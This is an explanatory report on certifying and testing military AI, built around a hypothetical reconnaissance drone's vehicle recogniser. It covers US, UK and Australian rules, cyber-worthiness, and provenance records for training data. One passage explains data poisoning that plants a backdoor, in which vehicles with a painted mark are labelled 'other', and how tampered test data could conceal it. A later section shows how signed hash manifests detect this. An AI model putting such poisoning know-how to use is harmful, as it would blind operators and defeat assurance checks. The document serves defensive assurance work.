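# Assuring military AI systems: training data certification, testing standards and cyber-worthiness

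## What it means to certify a military AI system

Military AI assurance is the process of checking whether an AI-enabled system (equipment or software that relies wholly or partly on an AI model) is fit for an armed force to use. It covers the data used to build the model, the system's performance in the conditions of use, and its ability to keep working under cyber attack. The force does these checks before fielding a system and repeats them when the system or its surroundings change. At the end, an official signs a document certifying only that a specific version of the system, doing a specific task under specific conditions, carries a risk the force is willing to accept.

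Signing such documents is routine for aircraft but harder for AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee report advising the US Air Force, concludes that the service's existing test processes do not carry over directly, because AI depends on data, is hard to inspect, adapts, and gives probabilistic answers.

A hypothetical reconnaissance drone carries a vehicle recogniser. Its developer trained the recogniser on 120,000 images from four sources, in which people had labelled each object as an enemy vehicle or as something else. When the recogniser classes an object as an enemy vehicle, an alert appears on an operator's screen, and the operator checks every alert. The armed force requires the recogniser to find at least 90% of enemy vehicles and to wrongly flag at most 1% of other objects.

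The 1% requirement can still allow many false alerts. If a flight passes over 100 enemy vehicles and 10,000 other objects, a recogniser that exactly meets both requirements produces 90 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so more than half of the alerts the operator checks are false.

### Where the system's logic comes from

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the decision rules and a reviewer can read them. The same is true of older forms of AI such as expert systems, which follow if-then rules that people wrote. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats these older systems as "just software", subject to standard software tests.

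A machine-learning model gets its rules another way. It is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable coefficients, the *model weights*. In symbols it is f(x; w), where x stands for an input image, w for all the weights together, and the output is a score for "enemy vehicle". *Training* is the search for a good w. A training program runs labelled images through the function, compares the scores with the labels, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times, aiming for a low average error over the training images:

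(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of images, yᵢ is the label on image xᵢ, and L measures the error on a single image. Developers also check the model on images outside the training set, because a model can reach a low error by fitting chance patterns in the training data that will not recur. *Inference* means using the trained function. On the drone, the weights stay fixed and the onboard processor computes a score for each new image.

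An inspector could read every line of the training program and the inference program, find no fault in either, and still not know how the recogniser handles a lorry under camouflage netting. That depends on w, which came from the images. Reading w directly does not help much. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, as the Department of Defense notes in its guidebook, and the individual numbers generally have no plain meaning in terms of inputs and outputs. Code review is still useful because a bug in the alert display can also cause vehicles to be missed.

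Even the code and the training data together do not fully determine the system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires testers to allow for the possibility that repeated training runs on the same inputs yield different models. They must also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for different hardware, as the drone's developer might do to fit a small onboard processor. An official can therefore sensibly certify only a particular set of weights running on particular hardware and software.

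According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing, which might make inspection unnecessary, is infeasible for many AI components because their outputs are hard to predict and can shift with small changes in the input. A recogniser's correct answer on one image is weak evidence that it will be right about a nearly identical one. Certification therefore rests on an argument from several kinds of partial evidence. People in the field use five words for parts of that argument, often loosely.

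### Verification, validation, certification, authorization and assurance

| Term | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Whether the system meets its specification | Testers run withheld images through the recogniser and count whether it finds 90% of vehicles and flags at most 1% of other objects |
| Validation | Whether the system suits its intended use in the real world | Drone crews use it over realistic terrain and find out whether they can keep up with the alerts |
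| Certification | Whether a competent authority attests that the system meets stated criteria | An airworthiness official signs that the drone, with the recogniser's processor aboard, is safe to fly within set limits |
| Authorization | Whether a named official accepts the risk of running it | A senior officer lets the recogniser connect to a military network, knowing of one weakness that nobody has fixed |
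| Assurance | Whether the evidence as a whole justifies confidence in a claim | A written case links "fit for reconnaissance in this region" to data records, test results and attack reports |

The alert arithmetic shows how a system can pass verification and fail validation. A recogniser that meets both required numbers may still produce more false alarms than its operator can handle, in which case the requirement is at fault.

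"Validation" also has a second sense in machine learning, which causes confusion. Engineers use a *validation dataset* to tune a model during development, so a developer who reports good validation results may mean only that the model did well on that dataset. The Department of Defense uses the military sense for data as well as for models. Verifying a dataset means establishing that it is good enough to train a credible model, and validating it means establishing that it supports a model suited to the mission and environment. American documents add *accreditation*, the official acceptance of a model for a specific purpose, which is close to certification.

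Certification attests that a system meets set criteria, while authorisation is a decision, by someone with the standing to make it, to accept the *residual risk* that remains after all safeguards. Australian Defence rules, as the Australian National Audit Office summarises them, forbid any information system to handle official information before someone has authorised it, and require more senior staff to make the decision as the residual risk rises. A single document often records both acts, as in aviation.

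Assurance is the broadest of the five terms, and testing is only one part of it. The National Academies committee uses the analyst D. M. Tate's description of the purpose of testing, which is to produce the evidence that completes an assurance argument. Without that argument, the official has to guess what a test report supports.

### What an airworthiness certificate covers

Aviation has the most developed form of certification, and its certificates are narrower than the everyday word "airworthy" suggests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) defines airworthiness as the ability of an air system's configuration to begin, sustain and complete flight safely within approved usage limits. Airworthiness therefore applies to a particular build for particular uses, not to an aircraft type in general.

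Each military department names an airworthiness authority, an individual at general-officer level or the civilian equivalent. An organisation that is sufficiently independent of the acquisition programme and of operational pressure manages the process. Engineers assess the aircraft against published criteria, and the assessment may or may not end in an approval. If it does, the authority must issue the approval before flight, with the residual safety risks accepted at the proper level. Where no timely assessment is possible, the authorities give commanders a way to fly missions with practical measures to limit the risk.

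*Military Type Certificate Instructions* (2020), a US Air Force template, has fields for the issue date, an expiry in calendar time or flight hours, the serial or tail numbers, the configuration, and any terms and conditions. Flight authorizations also record restrictions, intended usage and accepted risks, according to the US Air Force bulletin that describes them.

Airworthiness approval applies to a particular configuration of an aircraft. The Department of the Air Force (2024) therefore applies its airworthiness process to any change in the form, fit, function or interface of in-service hardware or software, including temporary changes such as carry-on equipment and portable electronics. The authority can build on earlier work when it assesses the modified aircraft.

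Most of this carries over to the recogniser. Its certificate would have to identify the exact weights, camera, processor and surrounding software, and state the *operating conditions*, meaning the range of places, weather, targets, sensors and tasks for which the approval holds. If the developer retrains the model overnight on 5,000 new images, the weights change and the old signature no longer covers the model on the drone. The drone's airworthiness approval would not be a substitute, because it concerns safe flight and does not cover whether the recogniser can tell a tank from a tractor.

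The comparison with aviation is imperfect in two ways. First, aircraft modifications are comparatively slow, while developers may update a model frequently, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that somebody must judge each time whether the revised model needs validating again. Second, aviation describes the operating environment largely in quantities that instruments can measure, such as temperature, load and moisture, but no gauge on the drone directly measures how closely the fields below resemble the training images. The National Academies committee regards it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. A recogniser can therefore end up operating outside the conditions it was approved for, even if none of its components has changed.

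Aviation also suggests how far countries can get towards a common certificate. The European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) revised every criterion to align with the American airworthiness handbook. National authorities still make their own certification decisions. The eighth issue of the UK Government's *RA5810*, for instance, required a British authority to ensure that new military air systems were certified before their release to service. An American authority may base its own approval on a foreign one, but only after examining the foreign process and addressing gaps in configuration, mission and environment.

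Military AI lacks even that much common ground, because no single international certificate for it appears to exist, though this is hard to prove and a new agreement could change it. Even within one country, several separate authorities are responsible for the key certifications that the Department of Defense lists for AI-enabled systems, which include safety, cyber security, interoperability and airworthiness. An ally that wanted to buy the drone would have to ask which official had certified which property.

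### From airworthiness to cyber-worthiness

Australia's armed forces adapted the idea of airworthiness, which developed mainly around accidents and wear, to deal with deliberate attack. The country's defence department raised the prospect of "cyber-worthiness" in a research paper in mid-2017. The first confirmation that it had put the idea into practice appears to be iTnews' *Defence begins 'cyber-worthiness' ratings* (2018), which reports on a Senate hearing where Vice Admiral Ray Griggs described the work of a new information warfare unit. The unit was rating equipment and systems before operations, so that forces sent abroad would be seaworthy or airworthy "and also cyberworthy". Griggs said the notion was similar to the older two, though not the same, and thought Australia had probably coined the name. *Integrating Cyber-Survivability into ADF Platform Development* (Joiner, 2016) had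 already addressed the same concern under the name "cyber-survivability". Joiner had earlier run test and evaluation for the Australian Defence Force (ADF).

By 2021 the rating had grown into a framework. In a talk that July, Coyle, then Head of Information Warfare, explained that conventional cyber security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, whereas cyber-worthiness is "rooted in survivability" and concerns whether the mission can continue. On that view, the drone's cyber-worthiness covers the ground station and the laptop that loads updates as well as the recogniser. It also depends on whether the crew can still search for vehicles by eye once an attacker has silenced the alerts.

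Cyber-worthiness takes its name from airworthiness, but it is slightly less definite than the name suggests. Coyle illustrates airworthiness with a yes-or-no question about whether an aircraft may fly, but describes cyber-worthiness as context-dependent and as a framework for managing risk and improving continuously. This suits an opponent who adapts, but it makes it harder to define what counts as a pass. *Prioritising Mission Survivability through Defensive Cyber Operations* (Sobb and Turnbull, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, tying it to the design of secure, ready and compliant systems, and calls the protection of mission outcomes "mission assurance". Coyle's broader sense, fitness to carry out a mission under cyber attack, is more useful for AI, because an attacker can defeat a recogniser without breaching anything that a compliance checklist covers, for example by changing how a vehicle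 looks from above.

Security is also becoming part of airworthiness. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority wants aircraft systems to be protected against hostile electronic interference, and wants later design changes to preserve that protection. Its chapter on the subject covers new crewed aircraft, not drones.

### Three bodies of evidence that depend on each other

An official deciding on the recogniser needs evidence about its data, performance and security. The data evidence should show where the 120,000 images came from, whether their labels are right, and whether the images cover the intended conditions. The performance evidence should show whether the system achieves its 90% and 1% figures, both on images the developer has never seen and in the field. The security evidence should show whether an opponent can tamper with the data, the model or the network. Different teams usually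 gather these kinds of evidence, so the official may be tempted to treat each as a separate formality.

Suppose an opponent had access to one of the four image sources and had every vehicle with a certain painted mark labelled "other". This is *data poisoning*, tampering with data to change a model's behaviour, and it creates a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. The recogniser might still find 94% of the vehicles in the test images, because none of them has the mark. That figure would be accurate, but it would no longer support the claim that the system finds enemy vehicles, since the enemy could paint the mark on its own vehicles to hide them. If the opponent had also tampered with the test images, the figure itself would be worthless. The Department of Defense accordingly includes manipulation of validation and test data in its manual's definition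 of poisoning.

Problems can also start with performance. In a winter trial, the recogniser detects only 60% of vehicles in snow, so the data team's statement that the images covered the intended conditions was wrong, or at least too generous. The developer adds snow scenes and retrains the model. This produces new weights, so the security team's attack results describe a model that is no longer in use. Some of those results may well still hold, and somebody has to decide which.

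A security breach does the quickest damage. If an intruder swaps the weights file on a maintenance laptop, the data records and test reports will still be accurate, but they will describe a different recogniser from the one on the drone.

A Department of Defense table shows which of eight kinds of approval or review are affected by each of six machine-learning problems. Poor data quality affects six of the eight: responsible-AI review, safety, cyber security, autonomous-weapons review, airworthiness, and the checking of the data itself. Weak *robustness*, meaning performance that drops sharply under some inputs or conditions, affects all eight. The safety engineers and the airworthiness office therefore also need to know about any flaw the cyber team finds in the images, and these offices answer to different authorities.

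## Which rules apply and who signs

No single rulebook lists everything a military AI system must pass, so the programme office, the team that buys and manages the system, has to work out which obligations apply. It starts by describing the features that determine this, mainly the system's function, its autonomy and how the force is buying it. Then it sorts the rules by how legally binding they are, because a statute and a memo can use the same wording. For each remaining requirement, it records who produces the evidence, who checks it and who accepts the risk.

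### Classifying the drone

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely. It does not apply to the drone, which is unarmed and sends alerts to a screen.

Suppose the force later fits a missile to the drone. The Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If the crew chooses every target and the recogniser only points out candidates, the armed drone is semi-autonomous. It must still leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the 2023 text exempts it from senior review as long as it has no autonomous mode. If the drone can fire at whatever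 the recogniser flags, a panel of the department's most senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Both versions could use the same model weights, because the classification depends on what the rest of the system does with a high score from the recogniser.

Some arrangements are harder to classify. For example, an alert might go straight to an artillery unit's targeting display, where an officer has a few seconds to accept or reject it. The drone is still unarmed, but the recogniser has become part of how a weapon finds its target. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for tightening the directive's definitions of autonomy. Until that happens, a programme manager in this position would do better to ask for a ruling early than to rely on the word "unarmed".

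The Department of Defense applies its December 2024 manual on operational testing to AI-enabled systems on every pathway of its acquisition system, and to non-standard acquisitions such as missile defence. Choosing a faster pathway changes the drone's schedule and paperwork but doesn't exempt it from the manual.

### Statute, waivable policy and guidance

Congress sets the requirements that officials cannot waive on their own authority. Title 10 of the US Code establishes a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and bars major acquisition programmes from full-rate production until they complete initial operational testing. A recogniser bought as an upgrade is probably too small to fall under that rule, but the drone programme it belongs to might be large enough. Congress has also begun to legislate on AI directly. For example, section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act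 concerns the security of AI models.

Presidential memoranda rank below statute and bind the departments they address. The department's own directives, instructions and manuals come next. Staff must follow all of these, but senior officials can amend or waive the department's own issuances. Guidebooks and many memos carry less weight. In 2021 the Pentagon circulated a memo with six tenets of "responsible AI", covering matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz directed a review of how projects follow them for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), she says the memo lacks the standing of a department instruction, though the department has signalled that projects should follow it.

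GAO surveyed officials on ten projects. Four reported that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the memo, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 is too few to show how common neglect is, but the answers show that a project can make some progress without meeting the tenets.

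The Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI still gain force through the department's test manual, which requires every test strategy to document how the system aligns with them. The principles are that AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The drone's programme manager could treat the 2021 memo as advice and still breach the manual by leaving these principles out of the test strategy.

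The legal review of weapons settles whether a force could lawfully use a weapon. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes it from the senior review of autonomy and from test and evaluation. The United States has conducted legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, and a department directive requires them today. The United Kingdom and Australia have a treaty duty to review new weapons under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined. An American official might therefore be able to waive the review, but the law of war would still govern how the force used the weapon.

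### What the test manual covers

The manual is the most detailed binding American text on testing military AI. It applies across the department, and its main requirements concern the *test and evaluation strategy*, which sets out what a programme will test and how. The recogniser's strategy must contain data cards and model cards, short documents on how the developer made the dataset and the model and where each is known to fail. It must also define the performance metrics, explain how testers will build and maintain the test data, and include plans for evaluating the crew and the system together, assessing safety, and monitoring the recogniser after fielding.

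Operational testers need access to the developer's training data, trained parameters and training methods in enough detail to evaluate the developer's own performance results. Under the manual, they therefore work with the programme manager on the acquisition contract. If the drone's contract gives the force only a finished model that it cannot inspect, the programme manager may have to buy that access later, at whatever price the developer asks.

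The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because the department considers the test procedures for it the most mature. It therefore covers the recogniser, which is trained on labelled images. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI such as large language models. The department intends to extend it to those types when test procedures for them mature. If the developer adds a language model that summarises each flight's alerts in writing, the manual will still cover the recogniser but not the language model, even though the same operator reads the output of both.

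The department wrote the manual expecting to update it, so a programme office should check the department's directives website for an issue later than December 2024 before relying on any paragraph. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves any exception to the manual for systems on the Director's oversight list.

### The orders of 2026

The January 2026 strategy opened a second route to an exception. By then the department had adopted "Department of War" as a secondary name, under a September 2025 executive order cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In the strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under its Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. The Secretary lists test and evaluation, certification, and authorizations to operate on military networks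 among the areas where he wants obstacles removed. The board could therefore waive most of the manual's requirements for the drone.

The memo does not mention the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, so it is unclear whether the board can waive a test that the Director wants to keep. A cautious programme manager would get both the board's and the Director's decisions in writing. The board presumably cannot waive a presidential order, because its power comes from the Secretary.

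Under the strategy, the Secretary also wants arrangements with AI vendors that let the department deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models in future. The aim suits commercial general-purpose models. It sets no deadline for the recogniser, because its developer built it for one customer and will never release it publicly. Most of the models the aim covers are generative, and the test manual does not apply to those, so the department is pressing for speed where it has the fewest binding test procedures.

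In June the President issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Its assurance clause requires national security agencies to assure that all AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that it operates in accordance with law and policy. They must also carry out testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Another part of the clause covers suppliers' power to disable or alter a system.

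The recogniser's 90% and 1% requirements express *reliability*, which means performing as required under given conditions. *Robustness* includes maintaining a level of performance "outside intended operating conditions", so a drone approved only for summer use would still need some evidence about snow, if only to show how badly its performance degrades. The memorandum sets no numerical threshold, however, and creates no right that an outside party could enforce in court. Its effect depends on the policies that agencies write to carry it out.

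The White House gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. Standard test methods for national security AI were due for review within 120 days. They would then be published "where appropriate", so some may never become public. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the two deadlines are 3 September and 3 October 2026.

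It is unclear whether the department met the September deadline. By early December there appears to have been no public announcement of a new directive, and no report that the department had missed the date. In late September Wood and Hamilton still wrote of revising the directive as a proposal, but that is weak evidence because they could have missed a new version. A programme can plan around the January 2023 text for now, as long as it confirms with the department's policy office that the text is still in force.

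Congress may change who does the testing. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line and operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. As of October 2026, only the Senate version contained the provision, and it won't affect the drone unless it becomes law. If it does, a command that wants autonomous systems quickly would also have authority to test them. That could bring testers closer to the people who use the equipment but make them less independent.

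On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to work towards an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. The office leading the work will try a new acquisition process that links operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

### Putting names to the evidence

For the American version of the drone, different officials generally sign for different decisions. The *milestone decision authority* is the official who decides whether an acquisition programme moves to its next stage.

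| Question | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the recogniser meet its specification? | Developer and programme manager | Government developmental testers | Milestone decision authority |
| Does it help crews find vehicles in realistic use? | Operational test agency, using data and access that the programme manager secures | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, if the system is on the oversight list | Milestone decision authority |
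| Can it run on the military network? | Programme security staff | Security assessors | Authorizing official |
| Is the drone safe to fly with the new processor aboard? | Programme engineers | Airworthiness engineers | Airworthiness authority |
| If armed, could the force lawfully use it? | Programme manager | Military lawyers | The service's legal review authority |
| If it can select and engage targets itself, does it satisfy Directive 3000.09? | Programme manager and testers | Policy and technical staff | Senior review officials |

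The first four rows apply to the unarmed drone, and no signature in one row stands in for another.

The table also shows that a changed model can go untested without anyone breaking a rule. Under the manual, the programme manager must ensure that testers get training data and model specifications, and must write the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. The operational testers rely on both the information and the criteria. If the programme manager defines a trigger as "a new model version" and the developer calls its overnight retraining a "data refresh", the drone could fly with untested weights. The programme office can prevent this by making any change to the weights file a trigger.

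### Other countries and alliances

Few other armed forces publish rules as detailed as these. The United Kingdom comes closest with Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence issued the first part as a directive in November 2024. For Australia, the firmest comparison is with Defence's rules on authorising information systems, which would govern the drone's network connection separately from the 2026 defence AI policy.

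| Document | Binding? | Who signs | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: operational test manual (2024) | Yes, within the department, but open to exceptions and waivers | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves exceptions for systems on the oversight list | Data and model cards, metrics, separate test data, safety evaluation, monitoring plan |
| United Kingdom: JSP 936, Part 1 (2024) | Yes, within the Ministry of Defence | Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee compliance in their organisations; higher ethical risk needs more senior approval | Ethical risk assessment, with safety and test evidence across the system's life |
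| Australia: rules on authorising information systems | Yes, within Defence | An authorising officer, more senior as residual risk rises | An assessment of residual security risk |
| European Defence Agency: white paper on trustworthy AI in defence (2025) | No | Nobody | None; it offers recommendations to member states and industry |
| NATO: principles of responsible use (2021) | A political commitment, not a test standard | Each ally under its own national rules | None prescribed |

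NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work in 2023 on a certification standard for responsible AI, but no version appears to be public. Even a formal NATO standard would bind only the allies that adopted it.

Britain's JSP 936 is organised around ethical risk and the officers responsible for it, while the American manual is organised around test planning and data. An American test report would help a British team show that the drone is reliable, but the team would still have to produce an ethical risk assessment, which the American report may not contain in usable form. A British test file might lack the separately held data that the American manual requires. An ally buying the drone could reuse much of the evidence but would need to obtain its own signatures.

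China appears to have no publicly accessible rules on testing or certifying military AI. Its 2021 position paper on military AI, submitted to a United Nations weapons conference, calls for human control over such systems but contains no test procedure and names no approving official. The People's Liberation Army may well have internal standards, so the lack of published ones is poor evidence that it fields untested systems.

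### Borrowing from civil aviation

Civil aviation regulators have worked longer on certifying components whose logic comes from data. Their normal method for software is to trace each requirement to the design, then to the code, then to a test of that code. This does not work for the recogniser, because no line of code implements "find a lorry under netting". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed *learning assurance*, in which the developer instead traces requirements to the data and the training process. EASA's fullest description of it is in its 2024 guidance on machine-learning applications.

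Engineers work in a fixed order. They first define the *operational design domain*, aviation's term for the operating conditions, and derive data requirements from it. If the recogniser's domain included snow, the requirements would specify how many snow images were needed and which vehicles and camera angles they must show. The engineers then collect data, check it against those requirements, train the model and measure its performance on unseen data. Next they convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's processor and verify it again, because conversion can alter its outputs. Finally, they check the data again, along with the training, against the original requirements.

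Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been developing a joint process standard along similar lines, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its first edition focuses on models that, like the recogniser, are trained before deployment and then stay fixed. Such an industry standard has legal weight only once a regulator accepts it as a way to comply.

Military authorities could adopt the order of work almost unchanged. Tracing requirements to data would have exposed the missing snow images before the winter trial, when the gap was easy to fix. The vocabulary needs more care. EASA uses "inference model verification" to mean checking the converted model on its target hardware, while the Department of Defense's manual uses it to mean checking the model's behaviour through operational test cases. A supplier that submitted a civil report under that heading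 could honestly believe it had met the American requirement when it had tested something else.

The assumptions about the environment need the most adaptation. An airline can ground an aircraft when conditions fall outside the approved domain, but a commander may have to fly a drone in them anyway. Civil aviation does address security, but a military vehicle recogniser faces an opponent with a constant incentive to make its inputs differ from the data the developer collected. A military version of learning assurance would need to include that opponent in the operating domain and repeat the data checks when the opponent changes its camouflage.

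Military certification has a wider purpose than civil certification, which mainly limits harm to people aboard and on the ground. A force that reuses civil safety evidence must therefore add evidence of mission performance.

### The argument over waivers

The argument for waiving requirements starts with the risks of delay. In the Department of War strategy, the Secretary accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that forces cannot rely on models that are months or years old. Wood and Hamilton oppose less rigorous review, but they concede that fielded models benefit from retraining on current data from the theatre of war, and that testing can take longer than the supplier needs to build the next version. A force that insists on finishing every test may therefore always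 be using an outdated model.

The snow trial can illustrate when that argument holds. Suppose each flight passes over 100 enemy vehicles in snow, and the approved recogniser finds 60 of them. The developer expects its update to find 90, but there is a 20% chance that retraining went wrong, in which case the update finds only 20. The untested update would then find an average of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 vehicles per flight, well above 60. On these numbers, a commander who had to choose between the approved recogniser and the untested update should take the update.

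Testing first does better once the test is over. If the test reliably catches a bad update, the force flies the good one 80% of the time and keeps the old one otherwise, for an average of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. The price is that every flight during the test still finds only 60. If the update will be current for N flights and the test takes D of them, testing first wins when

60D + 84(N − D) > 76N, that is, when N > 3D.

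An update that stays current for 30 flights is therefore worth testing if the test takes fewer than 10. That threshold rests on invented numbers and assumes that nobody notices a bad update in service, but the decision to test still depends on the length of the test relative to the life of the model. Shortening the test saves time, as skipping it would, but still catches the bad update.

A memo of 28 September 2026 would mostly shorten the approval process for weapons against hostile drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the Secretary told approvers to reuse other agencies' existing clearances, issue interim approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk, and give signed reasons for refusing a request. Legal reviews of the weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Most of these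 measures speed up the decision while keeping the test. The memo would not cover the reconnaissance drone.

The safety review rules would transfer to AI, but it would be harder to agree on what counts as a material change. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. People can usually agree on what counts as a material change to a missile launcher. A retrained recogniser keeps its name, casing and code, but its weights change. If the department treated retraining as immaterial, reusing the earlier review would in effect waive the review of the retrained system.

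Part of the case against waivers is that the arithmetic treats failures as random, whereas an enemy who poisons an update can choose when it fails, perhaps on the one flight that screens a convoy's route. The arithmetic also needs an estimate of how often updates go wrong, and a force that stops testing can no longer make one. Wood and Hamilton add that many seemingly needless rules exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly, and that cutting bureaucracy does not make machine learning technically easier to test quickly.

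Their own remedy is to place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, available at each company's discretion, so that review runs alongside development. A review that begins only when a system is ready to deploy comes too late to keep pace, and any defect it finds forces rework on every version built since the defect arose. With an adviser in the firm, the drone's developer might have heard about winter operations before it collected its 120,000 images. But a company could choose not to consult its advisers, and an adviser who has worked beside the engineers for a year is badly placed to judge their work, so the people who check the evidence would still have to come from outside the firm.

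## Recording where training data came from

Many people handled the recogniser's 120,000 images before the developer trained on them. Outside checkers need a *provenance* record, which documents where the data came from and everything anyone has done to them since. Engineers can also use the record to trace faults. If the recogniser keeps missing lorries in deep shade, they can look up which source supplied the shaded images and who labelled them.

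### What goes into the record

The record starts with who took each image, where, when and with what camera. Suppose counterintelligence officers learn that an opponent had access to one supplier's servers from March to May. The developer can remove the suspect images and keep the rest only if the record gives each image's supplier and date.

The record also needs to list the uses that law and contract permit for each source, because a licence to train a model may not include the right to show the images to government testers or to reuse them in another programme.

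It also needs each source's security classification, which limits who can label the images and where training can take place. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued guidance on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which co-wrote it, advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input data. If the force applied that rule to training images, one secret batch could make the drone's alerts secret, and some operators might lack the clearance to read them. The guidance is voluntary, although CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review it.

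The record should state which people or firm labelled the data, what written instructions they followed, and how they settled disagreements. One service might label a burnt-out tank as an enemy vehicle while another might not. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) argues that data cards alone don't solve this. Without binding standards for the cards and the labels, one service's data remain incompatible with another's for retraining and independent testing, even if both document their data well.

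Developers also crop, resize and compress images. Under the joint guidance, they should document each lasting change in a new entry. These records matter because resizing can shrink a vehicle from 40 pixels long to 10, leaving the label correct but the vehicle barely visible.

The record should label synthetic images and list the software and settings that produced them. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) identifies unrealistic background noise in synthetic data as a main cause of poor performance after deployment. Nagy found no official guidance at the time on whether training data should come from live operations or simulation. If the record separates real images from synthetic ones, testers can check whether the recogniser does worse on real scenes.

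Finally, the record gives the dataset a version number and a custodian, the named person who controls changes to it. When the developer adds 5,000 images overnight, version 1.0 becomes version 1.1, and each weights file should cite the version that produced it. A completed data card for the recogniser might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Vehicle images, version 1.0, 120,000 images |
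| Purpose | Training a model to tell enemy vehicles from other objects, seen from above |
| Sources | A: the force's own drone flights, 48,000. B: an ally's exercises, 30,000. C: a commercial image supplier, 27,000. D: computer-generated scenes, 15,000 |
| Rights | A: owned by the force. B: training and testing only. C: the developer may train on them but may not show them to others. D: usable for any government purpose |
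| Classification | A and B: official use only. C and D: unclassified |
| Labelling | Two people per image, with a third to settle disagreements; instructions version 3 |
| Changes | All images cropped and resized; originals kept for A, B and D |
| Known gaps | No snow; few vehicles under netting; original photographer unknown for 9,000 images from C |
| Integrity | Signed manifest covering images and labels |
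| Custodian | The developer's data manager; the programme office holds a second copy of the manifest |

### How a hash exposes a changed image

Anyone with access to the files could alter an image after the developer completed the card. A *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the whole file, reveals such changes. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing even one pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given code.

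A *manifest* lists every file in the dataset with its hash. The custodian then adds a *digital signature*, a value computed from the manifest with a private key that only the custodian holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact manifest.

Suppose the hash of image 047213 begins 9f3a when the custodian signs the manifest. A month later, an intruder edits the image to add a mark to the vehicle in it. Before the next training run, a program hashes the image again, gets a code beginning c41e, and finds that it doesn't match the manifest. If the intruder also writes the new hash into the manifest, the image matches the manifest, but the manifest no longer matches its signature, and the intruder can't produce a new signature without the custodian's private key.

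When a check fails, the joint guidance tells the data owner to abort training and audit the database. The cause may be harmless, since re-saving a photograph in another format also changes its hash.

An intruder who steals the private key, or a dishonest custodian, can pass both checks. The guidance therefore recommends a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, with each revision signed by whoever made it. The second copy of the manifest at the programme office also helps reveal tampering, because a custodian who replaced the developer's copy would leave two versions that don't match.

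An inspector can check that one image belongs to a signed dataset without opening the rest. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a hash tree, in which a program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, until one root hash remains for the developer to sign. For 120,000 images, the tree has 17 levels above the images, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The developer gives the inspector the image and 17 hashes, and the inspector recomputes the root.

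### What a valid signature leaves open

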